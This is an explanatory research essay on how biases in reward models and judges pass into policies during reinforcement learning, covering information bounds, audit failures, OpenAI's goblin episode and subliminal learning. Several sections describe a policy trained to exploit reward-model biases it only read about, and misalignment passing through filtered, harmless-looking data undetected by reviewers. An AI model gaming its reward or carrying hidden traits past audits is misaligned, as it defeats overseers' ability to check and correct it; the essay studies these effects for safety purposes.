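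Nearly equal scores are a more realistic hope than exactly equal ones. If $b$ stays within a thousandth of a point of zero and $\beta = 0.1$, the formula for the best policy limits the change in the odds between two answers to a training prompt to about 2%. But GRPO's division magnifies small differences between tied answers, which weakens this guarantee. The formula also treats each prompt separately, so it gives no limit for questions about birds when the training was on sums.

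Equal scores make it impossible for the policy to inherit the owl-liking reward model's bias, as long as the scores are that model's only influence on training. Adding a constant to the scores for each prompt doesn't change this. The policy also can't inherit a trait that the reward model represents but doesn't use, provided the output layer gives the trait no weight on any answer the policy might write.

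A clean audit gives no such protection, because the scores may differ on answers that nobody checked. Skalse and colleagues describe a similar problem for a reward function learned in one environment and used in another. If the two environments lead to very different states, they write, no guarantee carries over, and the rewards in the new states depend mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies. Language models have the same problem with unfamiliar answers. Skalse and colleagues also prove a stronger result, that small differences in how actions lead to new states can leave the learned reward almost unconstrained. That proof doesn't transfer easily to language models, because choosing a token always has the same effect of adding it to the text.

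Unrelated text does not guarantee an unbiased score either. Its meaning does not restrict $b$, which, for example, could be zero for every list of numbers or could favour lists with many sevens.

### Routes that bypass the score

Even perfectly equal scores would not keep a bias out of the policy if the reward model influenced the policy in some other way. For example, a developer who copies the reward model's parameters into the policy also copies any traits that don't affect its scores.

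The plainest case is a policy that starts as a copy of the reward model. This is uncommon for reward models that have lost their word-predicting layer, but a judge is an ordinary language model and could easily serve as both. The policy would then like owls before the first update. (A policy and a reward model built separately from the same starting model can also share a trait without either passing it to the other.)

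A bias could also reach the policy in a less obvious way, through PPO's value network. This second network estimates, at each token, what score the finished answer will get, and PPO compares the actual outcome with the estimate. Developers sometimes initialise it from the reward model, as OpenAI did in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. If PPO only subtracted the current token's estimate from the final score, the estimate would change the noise in the updates but not their average direction. However, PPO usually also mixes estimates for later tokens into the outcome. If the value network predicted high scores whenever a text drifted toward owls, PPO could give extra credit to the tokens that caused the drift, even though the real scores had no such pattern. This influence is probably small, because the value network is learning to predict the real scores and its error should shrink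 during training. GRPO has no value network, so it can't pass on a bias this way.

Developers also use reward models to choose fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning begins. The reward model still influences the policy through its scores, but it is scoring different texts, often written by people or other models. We can't infer anything about those scores from equal scores on the policy's own arithmetic answers. A constant added to every answer to a prompt can also matter here. Suppose the developer keeps every answer that scores at least 3.5, and the reward model adds half a point to all answers about birds. GRPO would cancel the bonus, but the filter would let more bird questions into the training data.

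A policy can also learn about a reward model from documents that describe it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built such a policy for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which tested whether investigators could discover a model's hidden objective. They first trained a language model on synthetic documents describing biases that reward models supposedly have, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases but not others.

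The resulting policy also showed biases from the group that had been left out. It had learned to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, including things that its training had never rewarded. The biases were invented for the experiment, so no actual reward model had to give chocolate higher scores. Inspecting scores would not have revealed the cause, which was in the documents.

Reading the documents may not have been enough on its own, because the second stage rewarded the policy for exploiting other biases on the list. That stage probably taught it to seek high scores from reward models in general, and the documents supplied the details. The researchers set out to produce this behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often it arises by accident. It does show that the screening-off argument needs an assumption about what the policy has read. Published studies of reward models'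 biases could end up in the training data of later language models, and a model that had also learned to seek high scores could use them in the same way.

### Whether one number is too narrow a channel

Another argument is that a trait can affect the scores, but not much of it could reach the policy. The reward model returns one number for an answer that may run to thousands of tokens, which seems like too little information to convey something as complex as a preference.

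When a trait can influence the policy only through the scores, the policy can't contain more information about the trait than the scores do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses the same information-theoretic bound for a designer who describes a goal in a message of $k$ bits. A reward function built from the message alone carries at most $k$ bits about the goal.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an AI company's study of low-compute fine-tuning methods, estimates how much information reinforcement learning supplies. A model that imitates text learns from every token, whereas a score supplies a roughly fixed amount of information per answer, however long the answer is. At one bit per answer, a run on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each supplied 320,000 bits, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained on 5.3 million answers, received 5.3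 million bits. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this is very little information for the computation involved.

The scores in a run of *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* could carry far more information than the one bit needed to record whether the judge prefers owls or herons. The run's 20,480 scored answers form 2,560 groups of eight. Each group has 40,320 possible orders, which is about 15 bits, so the order of the scores alone could carry up to about 39,000 bits.

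The limit does rule out copying a reward model's preferences in full. Specifying an arbitrary ranking of the 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary takes about 2 million bits, about fifty times what such a run could supply. A policy that ended up with the reward model's entire ranking must have got most of it from another source, such as a starting model they share. The argument is therefore strong evidence against a policy inheriting all of a reward model's preferences, but only weak evidence against it inheriting a single one.

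Having room for a bit does not put it there, of course. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the extreme case of a rater who pays no attention and picks answers by coin toss. Each label has one full bit of entropy and contains no information about which answer is better. For labels that depend only weakly on some quantity $\Delta$, the information in each label is approximately

$$I \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(\eta)\,\big(1-\sigma(\eta)\big)\,\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$$

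measured in nats, a unit equal to 1.44 bits. Here $\eta$ is the rater's general leaning toward one answer, and $\beta$ is the strength of the dependence (not the KL coefficient).

The same formula can describe a trait. Let $\Delta$ be +1 for a rater who likes owls and −1 for one who likes herons, with both equally likely, and set $\eta$ to zero. If the trait moves the log odds of a label by 0.1, each label carries about 0.0018 bits about it, so recovering the full bit takes at least 550 labels. If the trait moves the log odds by only 0.01, it takes at least 55,000, because the information falls with the square of the effect. A weak enough trait would therefore be lost in a short run with noisy labels.

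Unlike a human rater, a reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so random variation does not hide a small effect. Someone who had both the owl-liking model and its counterpart could often tell from a single unrounded score which of them had produced it. Training does not make this comparison, though, and most of the information in a score will never affect whether the policy likes owls.

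Work on mathematics provides evidence that small amounts of information can have large effects. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, froze a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and trained only 13 added numbers, totalling 26 bytes (208 bits). Training with GRPO raised the model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems to 91%. The paper gives the starting accuracy as 76%, but its main results table lists 88.2% for the same untrained model, using a baseline from another study, so the gain on this test may be much smaller than 15 percentage points. In that table, training the 13 numbers raised the average over six tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all parameters raised it to 55.2%.

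The 13 numbers adjusted the strength of patterns already in the model's weights and did not contain any mathematics. The researchers mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. A preference for owls could work the same way. The policy already has the word and its associations, so a small adjustment might be enough to make it choose owls more often.

Morris and colleagues also explain why a weak signal can accumulate. Features of an answer that correlate with the score repeatedly push the policy in the same direction, while the effects of unrelated features tend to cancel over many samples. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay whose author labels it speculative, argues similarly that reinforcement learning supplies few bits of information but that all of them concern the rewarded task. The essay assumes for simplicity that the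 reward is exactly what the developer wants. If the reward model is biased, the bias is part of the target, and the algorithm does not separate it from the rest.

According to the essay, reinforcement learning provides too few bits to teach a language from scratch, but it should succeed where the required change is only a few bits away from the starting model. By that standard, an existing policy could learn a preference for owls fairly easily, but it would be very unlikely to learn a long password that the reward model had memorised, because it would first have to write something close to the password by chance.

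## Biases that appear only on the policy's own answers

An auditor can score thousands of answers and still miss a bias that the policy later learns, because training changes which answers the policy writes. The auditor usually has to choose the answers before training begins, and takes them from a public benchmark or the starting model. By the end of training, the policy may routinely write answers that were too rare to turn up in the audit. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) calls the checked answers the "audit distribution" and the trained policy's answers the "policy-induced distribution". A reward model that is nearly perfect on the audit distribution can still be badly wrong on the policy-induced distribution.

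### A rare answer with a wrong score

Suppose a policy's answers to a prompt are good and worth 1 point each, except for one in 10,000, which is worth nothing. The reward model scores the good answers correctly but gives the worthless one 10 points. Its average error over the policy's answers is only 0.001 points, and an auditor who draws 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of never seeing a worthless one.

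Training can still make it common. It scores 9 points more than the other answers, so the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies its odds by $e^{9/\beta}$. It would make up 0.9% of the policy's answers with $\beta = 2$, 45% with $\beta = 1$, and 99.98% with $\beta = 0.5$. The average error on the starting policy's answers is 0.001 points in all three cases.

According to Lamparth and colleagues, Fluri and colleagues (2025) proved that a limit on a reward model's expected error cannot in general guarantee low regret, which is the gap between the true value of the trained policy's behaviour and the best value it could have reached. This is because expected error is an average over a fixed distribution, so a mistake on an answer with probability $p$ adds only $p$ times its size. If the average error is $\varepsilon$, the error on that answer could be as large as $\varepsilon/p$. The result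 concerns the worst case among reward functions that meet the error limit, so it doesn't show that most accurate reward models train bad policies.

A low average error guarantees a low error on every answer if the average is small compared with the probability of each possible answer. With ten possible answers, each making up at least 5% of the audit set, an average error of 0.001 would keep the error on every answer to at most 0.02 points. Language models are far from meeting this condition, because a particular answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 50%, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$.

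In actual training, the policy has to write the worthless answer before the reward model can reward it, which the formula does not account for. If the worthless answer's probability stays at one in 10,000, it has about an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 20,480 answers to prompts like this one. If it appears in a GRPO group with seven good answers, its advantage is +2.65 and each good answer gets −0.38. That makes it a little more likely to appear and be reinforced again. In the other 13% of runs, the policy never writes the worthless answer, so two runs with the same reward model could end very differently.

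### What happened when researchers penalised length

Developers often notice one bias, correct it and carry on training. Lamparth and colleagues studied what this does to biases that nobody was correcting. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO for 600 steps on the scores of a strong public reward model, minus a penalty for length:

$$\text{score} - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

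The experiment used penalties of $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each. As the penalty rose, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence also rose, from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right. The chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge did not change.

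Without the penalty, training left confidence and factual accuracy at the starting model's levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues call this pattern "reward bias substitution", in which correcting for one feature leads training to push the policy towards another feature that correlates with it.

A small example shows how a penalty on length can act on confidence. Suppose the policy can answer a question with "It was 1912" or with a version that adds a few words of doubt and takes five more tokens. The reward model scores both the same. With $\lambda = 8$, the version with the doubt now loses 0.4 points, so training favours the more confident answer. More generally, for a small penalty, the formula for the best policy implies that the average of any feature $\phi$ changes by approximately

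$$-\frac{\lambda}{100\,\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, n)$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and the covariance is over the policy's own answers to a prompt. If the more confident answers tend to be shorter, confidence rises.

This formula also makes it unclear how much the reward model contributed. A length penalty could produce overconfidence even if the reward model didn't favour confident answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that reward models do favour them, which would strengthen the effect, but their experiment doesn't separate the two causes. Training another policy on the length penalty alone would help. The fall in factual accuracy is also much larger than the rise in confidence, and may have a separate cause, such as having less room to recall related facts before answering.

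Correlated features do not always move together in training. In a separate study of 14,375 answers from eight language models, Lamparth and colleagues looked at replies to people whom users of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt. In the GRPO runs, their measure of sycophancy showed no statistically significant change, although this correlation suggests that a length penalty might make a policy more sycophantic. The two findings are compatible because the prompts and the measure were different, but the correlation alone would have been a poor basis for predicting the effect of training.

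### Why the audit passes

A common way to correct a bias is to estimate how strongly the scores depend on a feature across an audit set, then subtract that dependence. The corrected scores have zero dependence on the feature across that audit set by construction, so checking them on the same set would show success even if the correction did nothing useful for the answers the policy will write.

Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction by Huang and colleagues, which fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it, on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. However, that figure pools answers to different prompts, and training only compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models now tended to score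 shorter answers higher, and for three of them the correlation was larger in size than before the correction. On school mathematics problems, all five tended to score longer answers higher, and for the same four this tendency was stronger than before. When the researchers used the corrected scores to pick the best of several answers to each mathematics problem, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points for one reward model.

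Their main theorem is a broader result about audits. They construct four cases that have the same reward model, correction, audit set and true quality for every answer, and differ only in the starting policy. The correction improves the answers without shifting another unwanted feature in the first case, improves them but also shifts that feature in the second, shifts the feature without improving the answers in the third, and makes the answers worse in the fourth. Every measurement on the audit set is the same in all four cases, even for an auditor who knows the true quality of each answer.

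A length correction might favour confident answers as a side effect. Training could then make a policy more confident if its answers to the same prompt vary in confidence, but not if they are all equally confident, because there would be no differences for training to act on. The audit set is the same for both kinds of policy, so it can't show which kind a developer is about to train. The proof uses a simplified model in which features are normally distributed and scores depend on them linearly. It shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

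Lamparth and colleagues also prove that an auditor can distinguish the four outcomes by examining the answers of policies trained with and without the correction. This is nearly true by definition, since they define the outcomes by what happens to those answers. The auditor also needs a way to measure true quality and a complete list of unwanted features. Lamparth and colleagues advise testing a correction on at least two starting policies of different origins, either by training them briefly or by letting the reward model pick the best of many answers, and recording length, confidence and sycophancy each time.

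Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to rule out substitution. In five, the true quality of the answers fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Twelve others measured an improvement in the policy but did not track other unwanted features, and the remaining 13 did not measure the policy's true quality. Even a developer who followed the advice would find only biases on the list, as they acknowledge, and a liking for owls would not be on it.

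### How much of a bias reaches the policy

Even if the bias does show in the scores of answers that the policy writes, the policy could inherit it in a weaker or stronger form. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that training can amplify a bias the reward model has absorbed, whereas Chen and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a "lossy transmission process" that weakens it.

The KL penalty can weaken or exaggerate a reward model's bias, depending on its coefficient $\beta$. If the reward model scores one answer $d$ points above another, then under the Bradley-Terry model a rater would prefer the higher-scoring answer with odds of $e^{d}$ to 1. The best policy multiplies the starting policy's odds of giving that answer rather than the other by $e^{d/\beta}$. So for a reward model fitted this way, a coefficient above 1 weakens a bias and one below 1 exaggerates it, provided that training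 gets close to the best policy.

Chen and colleagues base their description on the experiment with rare markers in documents, where a reward-model bias of about half a point had only a small effect on the policy. They say this weakening is consistent with the KL penalty, but they did not test that by varying the penalty.

Given their settings, the KL penalty is unlikely to be the main cause. The coefficient was 0.04 for GRPO and 0.01 for PPO. If ordinary answers score the same with and without the marker, a difference of 0.48 points and a coefficient of 0.04 would multiply the odds of the feature in the optimal policy by $e^{12}$, or about 160,000. The measured increase was about 8%. GRPO standardises rewards, which makes this calculation rough, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. The comparison between algorithms is weak evidence for the same conclusion. PPO had the weaker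 penalty, so it should have passed on more of the bias if the penalty were the main limit, yet the average effect was slightly larger with GRPO. That difference was not statistically significant, and the algorithms also differed in other settings, including the learning rate.

Limited training is a better explanation. The policies made one pass through the data, and the bias could directly affect only the 1% of examples that contained the marker. When Chen and colleagues reduced that share to 0.5%, the effect on the policy shrank, and at 0.1% it almost disappeared. The reward models also learned from fewer marked examples in those runs, so a weaker bias in the reward models may explain part of the decline.

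The policy also had to produce the feature to be rewarded for it. In the simplest case, where each answer has its own adjustable parameter, the expected change to that parameter in one step is proportional to the answer's probability times its advantage. If the policy writes an answer one time in a thousand, the average change is therefore a thousandth of what the answer's advantage alone would suggest. A language model shares parameters between answers, so it can learn somewhat faster than this, but rare answers still start at a disadvantage. When designing the experiment, Chen and colleagues found that single unusual symbols were too rare for the policy to try, and they added an instruction to the prompts to insert the feature when the marker was present. Of the features they tested, random-looking strings of capital letters had the largest effect on the policy and runs of punctuation the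 smallest.

A reward model's bias should affect the policy more when it applies to most prompts, when it favours something the policy already does fairly often, and when training is long and the KL penalty is weak. A preference for long or flattering answers meets the first two conditions much better than a preference for a secret string of capitals.

### Editing the reward model and training again

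*BiasReducer* measures two such biases. The method searches for a direction in the reward model's internal state that varies with a feature such as length, then reduces the scoring layer's use of it. It can combine edits for up to four features, and it makes no edit that would lower accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than two percentage points.

The researchers trained two starting models with GRPO for 80 rounds, once with an original 7-billion-parameter reward model and once with the edited version. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, then judged the trained models' answers to 100 new prompts. The table gives the share of answers it judged needlessly long or sycophantic, the average length of all answers, and their quality on a scale from 1 to 10.

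| Policy | Needlessly long | Sycophantic | Words | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B before training | 53% | 6% | 274 | 4.24 |
| Trained on original scores | 74% | 8% | 331 | 4.29 |
| Trained on edited scores | 58% | 4% | 285 | 4.53 |
| Llama 3.2 3B before training | 66% | 6% | 301 | 3.85 |
| Trained on original scores | 70% | 11% | 318 | 4.02 |
| Trained on edited scores | 55% | 3% | 291 | 4.01 |

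For Qwen, the edit removed about three quarters of the increase in needlessly long answers. For Llama, it turned a small increase into a decrease. Since only the scoring layer differed within each pair of runs, the reward model is the likely cause.

The evidence is thin. With 100 prompts, the differences in needless length (16 and 15 percentage points) are a little more than twice their standard error. The sycophancy figures come from only a few answers, 8 against 4 for Qwen and 11 against 3 for Llama. Each starting model had only one pair of runs, so how much the results would vary with another random seed is unknown. The judge also checked for unsupported confidence, which rose in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, but the paper reports no results for it after GRPO. The edit may have reduced length while making something else worse.

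### Goblins in ChatGPT

The best-known case in a deployed system is described in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, a bias that an audit set would be unlikely to cover. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was not alarmed at the time, but it looked for the cause after a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

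The habit was strongest among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. This personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt asked for playful language, which probably accounts for some of the difference. To check whether training had contributed, OpenAI looked at answers its models had written during reinforcement learning and compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other answers to the same problem. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers that mentioned the creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

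The earlier arguments call for this comparison because it uses the policy's own answers and holds the problem constant. It was easy to make only because people had already noticed the goblins. OpenAI doesn't report the size of the score differences or what kind of model produced the signal. The signal may have favoured playful answers, which happened to contain more goblins, rather than the word "goblin" itself. In that case, replacing "goblin" with a duller word would leave most of the extra score in place. Either way, training would have made goblins more common.

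OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from the Nerdy training to the model's other behaviour. It also found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and describes a loop in which one round of training makes such words more common in the model's answers, which then become training data for a later round. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI does not report a run that repeated the training without the reward, so it is unknown how much of the increase came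 from the scores and how much from recycled answers.

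## How scores on unrelated text can move a preference

OpenAI's reward signal could make goblins more common because some answers mentioned them and others didn't. A list of numbers can't mention owls, yet language models have picked up a liking for owls by imitating such lists. Training on scores works differently from imitation, but the mathematics of a single update gives a condition under which scores on number lists change a preference.

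### Learning from a teacher's number lists

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) gave the effect its name. The researchers give one copy of a language model, the teacher, a preference for owls, for instance through its system prompt. The teacher writes lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384", and a filter discards any output that breaks a strict format. The researchers then train a second copy of the original model, the student, to imitate the remaining lists by raising the probability of each next token in them. After this training, the student names the owl as its favourite animal substantially more often than before. For comparison, the researchers also train a student on lists from a teacher without the owl prompt.

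The effect appeared with preferences for several animals and trees, and when students imitated computer code or worked mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. It also appeared with misalignment, a more worrying trait. Students that imitated a misaligned teacher's reasoning gave misaligned answers, even though the researchers had kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless.

Cloud and colleagues found evidence that the preference did not spread through hints the filter had missed. They read many examples themselves and asked language models to detect the trait in the data, but neither method found it. Changing the student's starting model gave stronger evidence. Lists from a teacher built on GPT-4.1 nano passed on its preference to a student built on the same model, but not to one built on Qwen2.5. A hint that any reader could understand should have affected both students.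 Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint.

### What one step of imitation guarantees

Cloud and colleagues also prove that if the student and the teacher start from the same parameters, a single, sufficiently small step of imitation moves the student toward the teacher, whatever inputs the student trains on.

A simplified version takes only a few lines. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting parameters and $\theta_0 + \delta$ the teacher's, where $\delta$ is small. For a given input, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the student's parameters by

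$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^\top J\,\delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, and the product is zero only if that change does not affect the outputs on this input. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives a similar result for one step. It adds that the alignment weakens when the student imitates few outputs relative to the width of the layer that feeds them.

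A student that moves toward the teacher overall can still move away from it in some parameters. Take a model with two parameters and one output, with $J = (1, 2)$ and $\delta = (0.1, 0)$. The outputs differ by 0.1, so the student's step is proportional to (0.1, 0.2). The first parameter moves in the same direction as the teacher's, but the second moves twice as far, even though the teacher never changed it.

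The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that every trait of the teacher transfers. If the teacher acquired $\delta$ through one gradient step on some objective, the student's step also improves the student on that objective. But a teacher that has trained for longer may have several new traits, and the outputs the student imitates may reveal little about a particular one.

In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then made a teacher from each by training it further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. Each student started from the original model and imitated only the teacher's digit outputs, on pictures of digits. With two convolutional networks, the student picked up almost none of the teacher's confusion between trousers and sandals. With a small fully connected network, the student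 confused them about 41% as often as its teacher did, and with a quantum neural network about 95% as often. All the students shared their teacher's starting parameters, but the networks differed in how much of the relevant parameter change showed in the digit outputs. Zhang and Chen estimated this share at roughly zero for the convolutional networks, 11% for the fully connected network and 73% for the quantum network.

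The theorem also covers only the first step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested later steps in a digit-recognition experiment adapted from Cloud and colleagues. Their network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits, and the student then learned to imitate only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of random noise. Across 100 runs, the student recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

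A tiny push can have a large effect if it keeps the same direction for long enough. At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction in which imitation pushed the student with the direction that would have improved its digit recognition. The two agreed on 78% of steps, but only slightly, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When they removed this agreement from every update, the student imitated the three outputs just as well, but its accuracy fell to 10%.

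They also tried a penalty, similar to the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, for departing from the starting model's outputs. The penalty was strongest at the beginning and faded to zero by the end. It slowed learning, but accuracy still reached 49%.

### From a text to copy to a score

The theorem depends on the term $J\delta$, the gap between the teacher's outputs and the student's. This term is absent in reinforcement learning because the policy generates its own lists, with no teacher outputs to copy. Each score measures only how a whole list compares with the policy's other lists.

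In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, however, the score is closer to imitation than most. The judge doesn't write a grade or a verdict. Its score for a list is the log-probability that the judge itself would write that list in reply to the same prompt:

$$r_J(x, y) = \log p_J(y \mid x)$$

A list gets a high score if a copy of the model told to love elephants would be likely to write it. The theorem still doesn't cover this setting, since training uses only one number per list. But the reason a trait might transfer at all depends on how the lists are scored, and most reward models and judges score answers in other ways.

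### How one update changes a preference

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* tracks a preference through training with the preference margin, $B$. This is the log-probability the policy gives one animal's name minus the log-probability it gives a rival's, averaged over 40 unfinished answers to questions about preferences, each ending just before an animal's name. If the policy gives "elephant" a probability of 3% and "tiger" 1% after one of these answers, the difference for that answer is $\log 3$, or about 1.10.

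Let $\nabla B$ be the direction in parameter space that raises the margin fastest. For a small change $\Delta\theta$, the margin changes by about $\nabla B \cdot \Delta\theta$. Substituting the GRPO update, with $A_i$ for the advantage of list $i$, gives

$$\Delta B \approx \eta \sum_i A_i\, k_i, \qquad k_i = \nabla B \cdot \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The number $k_i$ is how much the elephant margin changes when list $i$ becomes more probable. If $k_i$ is positive, reinforcing the list moves the policy toward elephants, and if it is negative, toward tigers. The list can be unrelated to either animal, because the same parameters produce both number lists and animal names. The connection may be as simple as shared letters. When the policy's task was to write invented words, replacing a letter with one from the name of the judge's favourite animal tended to raise $k$.

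Because $k_i$ is a product of two gradients, it is also how much more probable list $i$ becomes when the parameters move a little along $\nabla B$. The researchers can therefore measure it without any training. They nudge the starting policy toward elephants, then toward tigers, and compare each list's log-probability in the two cases.

The formula omits the KL penalty because it has no effect on the first update. At that point the policy is still identical to the starting model, so the penalty is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

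### Comparing two judges

The change in the margin under one judge mixes the judge's trait with everything else in the scores. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* therefore trains two policies from the same starting point, one with a judge that likes elephants and one with a judge that likes tigers, for example. Write $A_i^{E}$ and $A_i^{T}$ for the advantages that list $i$ gets from the two judges. Half the difference between the two changes in the margin is

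$$S \approx \eta \sum_i d_i\, k_i, \qquad d_i = \frac{A_i^{E} - A_i^{T}}{2}$$

The quantity $d$ is the difference in how much the two judges favour a list. It is positive when the elephant judge favours the list more than the tiger judge does.

Suppose the policy writes four number lists. The elephant judge scores them 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the tiger judge scores them 4, 2, 3 and 1. The scores differ only in how they rank the middle two lists. The elephant judge's advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and the tiger judge's are +1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and −1.34. So $d$ is 0, +0.45, −0.45 and 0.

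The table shows what one update does to the elephant margin for three possible sets of $k$, leaving out the learning rate.

| $k$ of the four lists | Change with the elephant judge | Change with the tiger judge | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, −0.1, 0 | +0.45 | +0.09 | +0.18 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | +0.27 | +0.27 | 0 |
| 0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0 | +0.09 | +0.45 | −0.18 |

The scores are the same in every row. In the first row, reinforcing the list that the elephant judge favours moves the policy toward elephants, so the preference transfers. In the second, reinforcing either of the middle lists has the same effect on the margin, so it doesn't matter which one the judge favours. In the third, reinforcing the middle list that the elephant judge favours moves the policy toward tigers, so the policy trained by this judge ends up with a weaker preference for elephants than the one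 trained by the tiger judge.

Every policy in the table moves toward elephants, even those with a judge biased toward tigers, because both judges rank the first list highest and that list's $k$ happens to be positive. With only the elephant judge, this shift would look like inheritance in all three rows. In the experiments themselves, the movement shared by both policies varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the part due to the trait.

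The advantages in a group sum to zero, so $d$ does too, and adding the same constant to every $k$ in the group changes nothing. The sum is therefore a covariance. For $N$ lists,

$$S \approx \eta N\, \mathrm{Cov}(d, k) = \eta N\, \mathrm{corr}(d, k)\, \sigma_d\, \sigma_k$$

where $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_k$ are the standard deviations of $d$ and $k$ over the lists. This has the same form as the condition from Shapira and colleagues for a model's tendency to agree with its user. The difference is that agreement is visible in an answer, whereas $k$ depends on the policy's parameters and nobody could read it off a list of numbers.

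The formula also explains why a faint trait isn't lost among much larger influences on the score. The trait accounts for only 0.4 to 4% of the two judges' effect on the scores, but the judges agree about nearly everything, and what they agree about largely cancels in $d$. It doesn't cancel completely, because GRPO divides each judge's scores by that judge's own standard deviation. In six of eight sets of lists, the trait's direct effect accounted for the correlation between $d$ and $k$, with the rescaling offsetting up to 45% of it. In another set, the rescaling nearly cancelled the direct effect.

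### Emission and absorption

The covariance can be zero because the judges' scores hardly differ, or because they differ on the wrong lists. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* measures each possibility separately, using lists that the starting policy wrote.

Emission is about the judges. Almost any change to a judge's prompt shifts its scores somewhat, so a difference between an elephant judge and a tiger judge doesn't yet show that the animal caused it. The researchers made eight versions of each judge, with different wordings of the prompt or different random seeds for the fine-tuning. They then compared how much the scores differ between versions with different animals and between versions with the same animal:

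$$\Lambda = \log \frac{\text{typical spread of score differences, different animals}}{\text{typical spread of score differences, same animal}}$$

The spread is a standard deviation among answers to the same prompt. If the spread is 1.5 points for judges with different animals and 1.2 for judges with the same animal, emission is $\log(1.5/1.2)$, or 0.22. An emission of zero means that changing the animal matters no more than rewording the prompt.

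Absorption is the correlation between $d$ and $k$. In the three rows of the table it is +0.89, 0 and −0.89. Real values ranged only from about −0.47 to +0.42 for judges built on the policy's own starting model. Because absorption is a correlation, it gives the direction of the push but not its size, which also depends on $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_k$. Strong absorption could still have little effect if the differences in advantage are tiny.

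In emission without absorption, the scores contain a real trace of a bias, but the trace never reaches the preference being measured. Someone with excellent statistical tools could find this trace and wrongly predict that the policy will inherit the bias. They could also make the opposite error, because the scores in the table are identical in every row and inspecting them cannot show which row applies. That depends on $k$, a property of the policy, much as the outcome in Lamparth and colleagues' theorem about audits depended on the starting policy.

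Calculating $d$ also requires a counterpart that differs only in the trait. For a judge that takes instructions, a second prompt is enough to create one, but a developer still has to know which trait to look for.

### Why a judge's scores might line up with a policy

The formula does not require $d$ and $k$ to be positively correlated. If judges' preferences over number lists were random, negative correlations would be as common as positive ones, and a policy would be as likely to move away from its judge's favourite animal as toward it.

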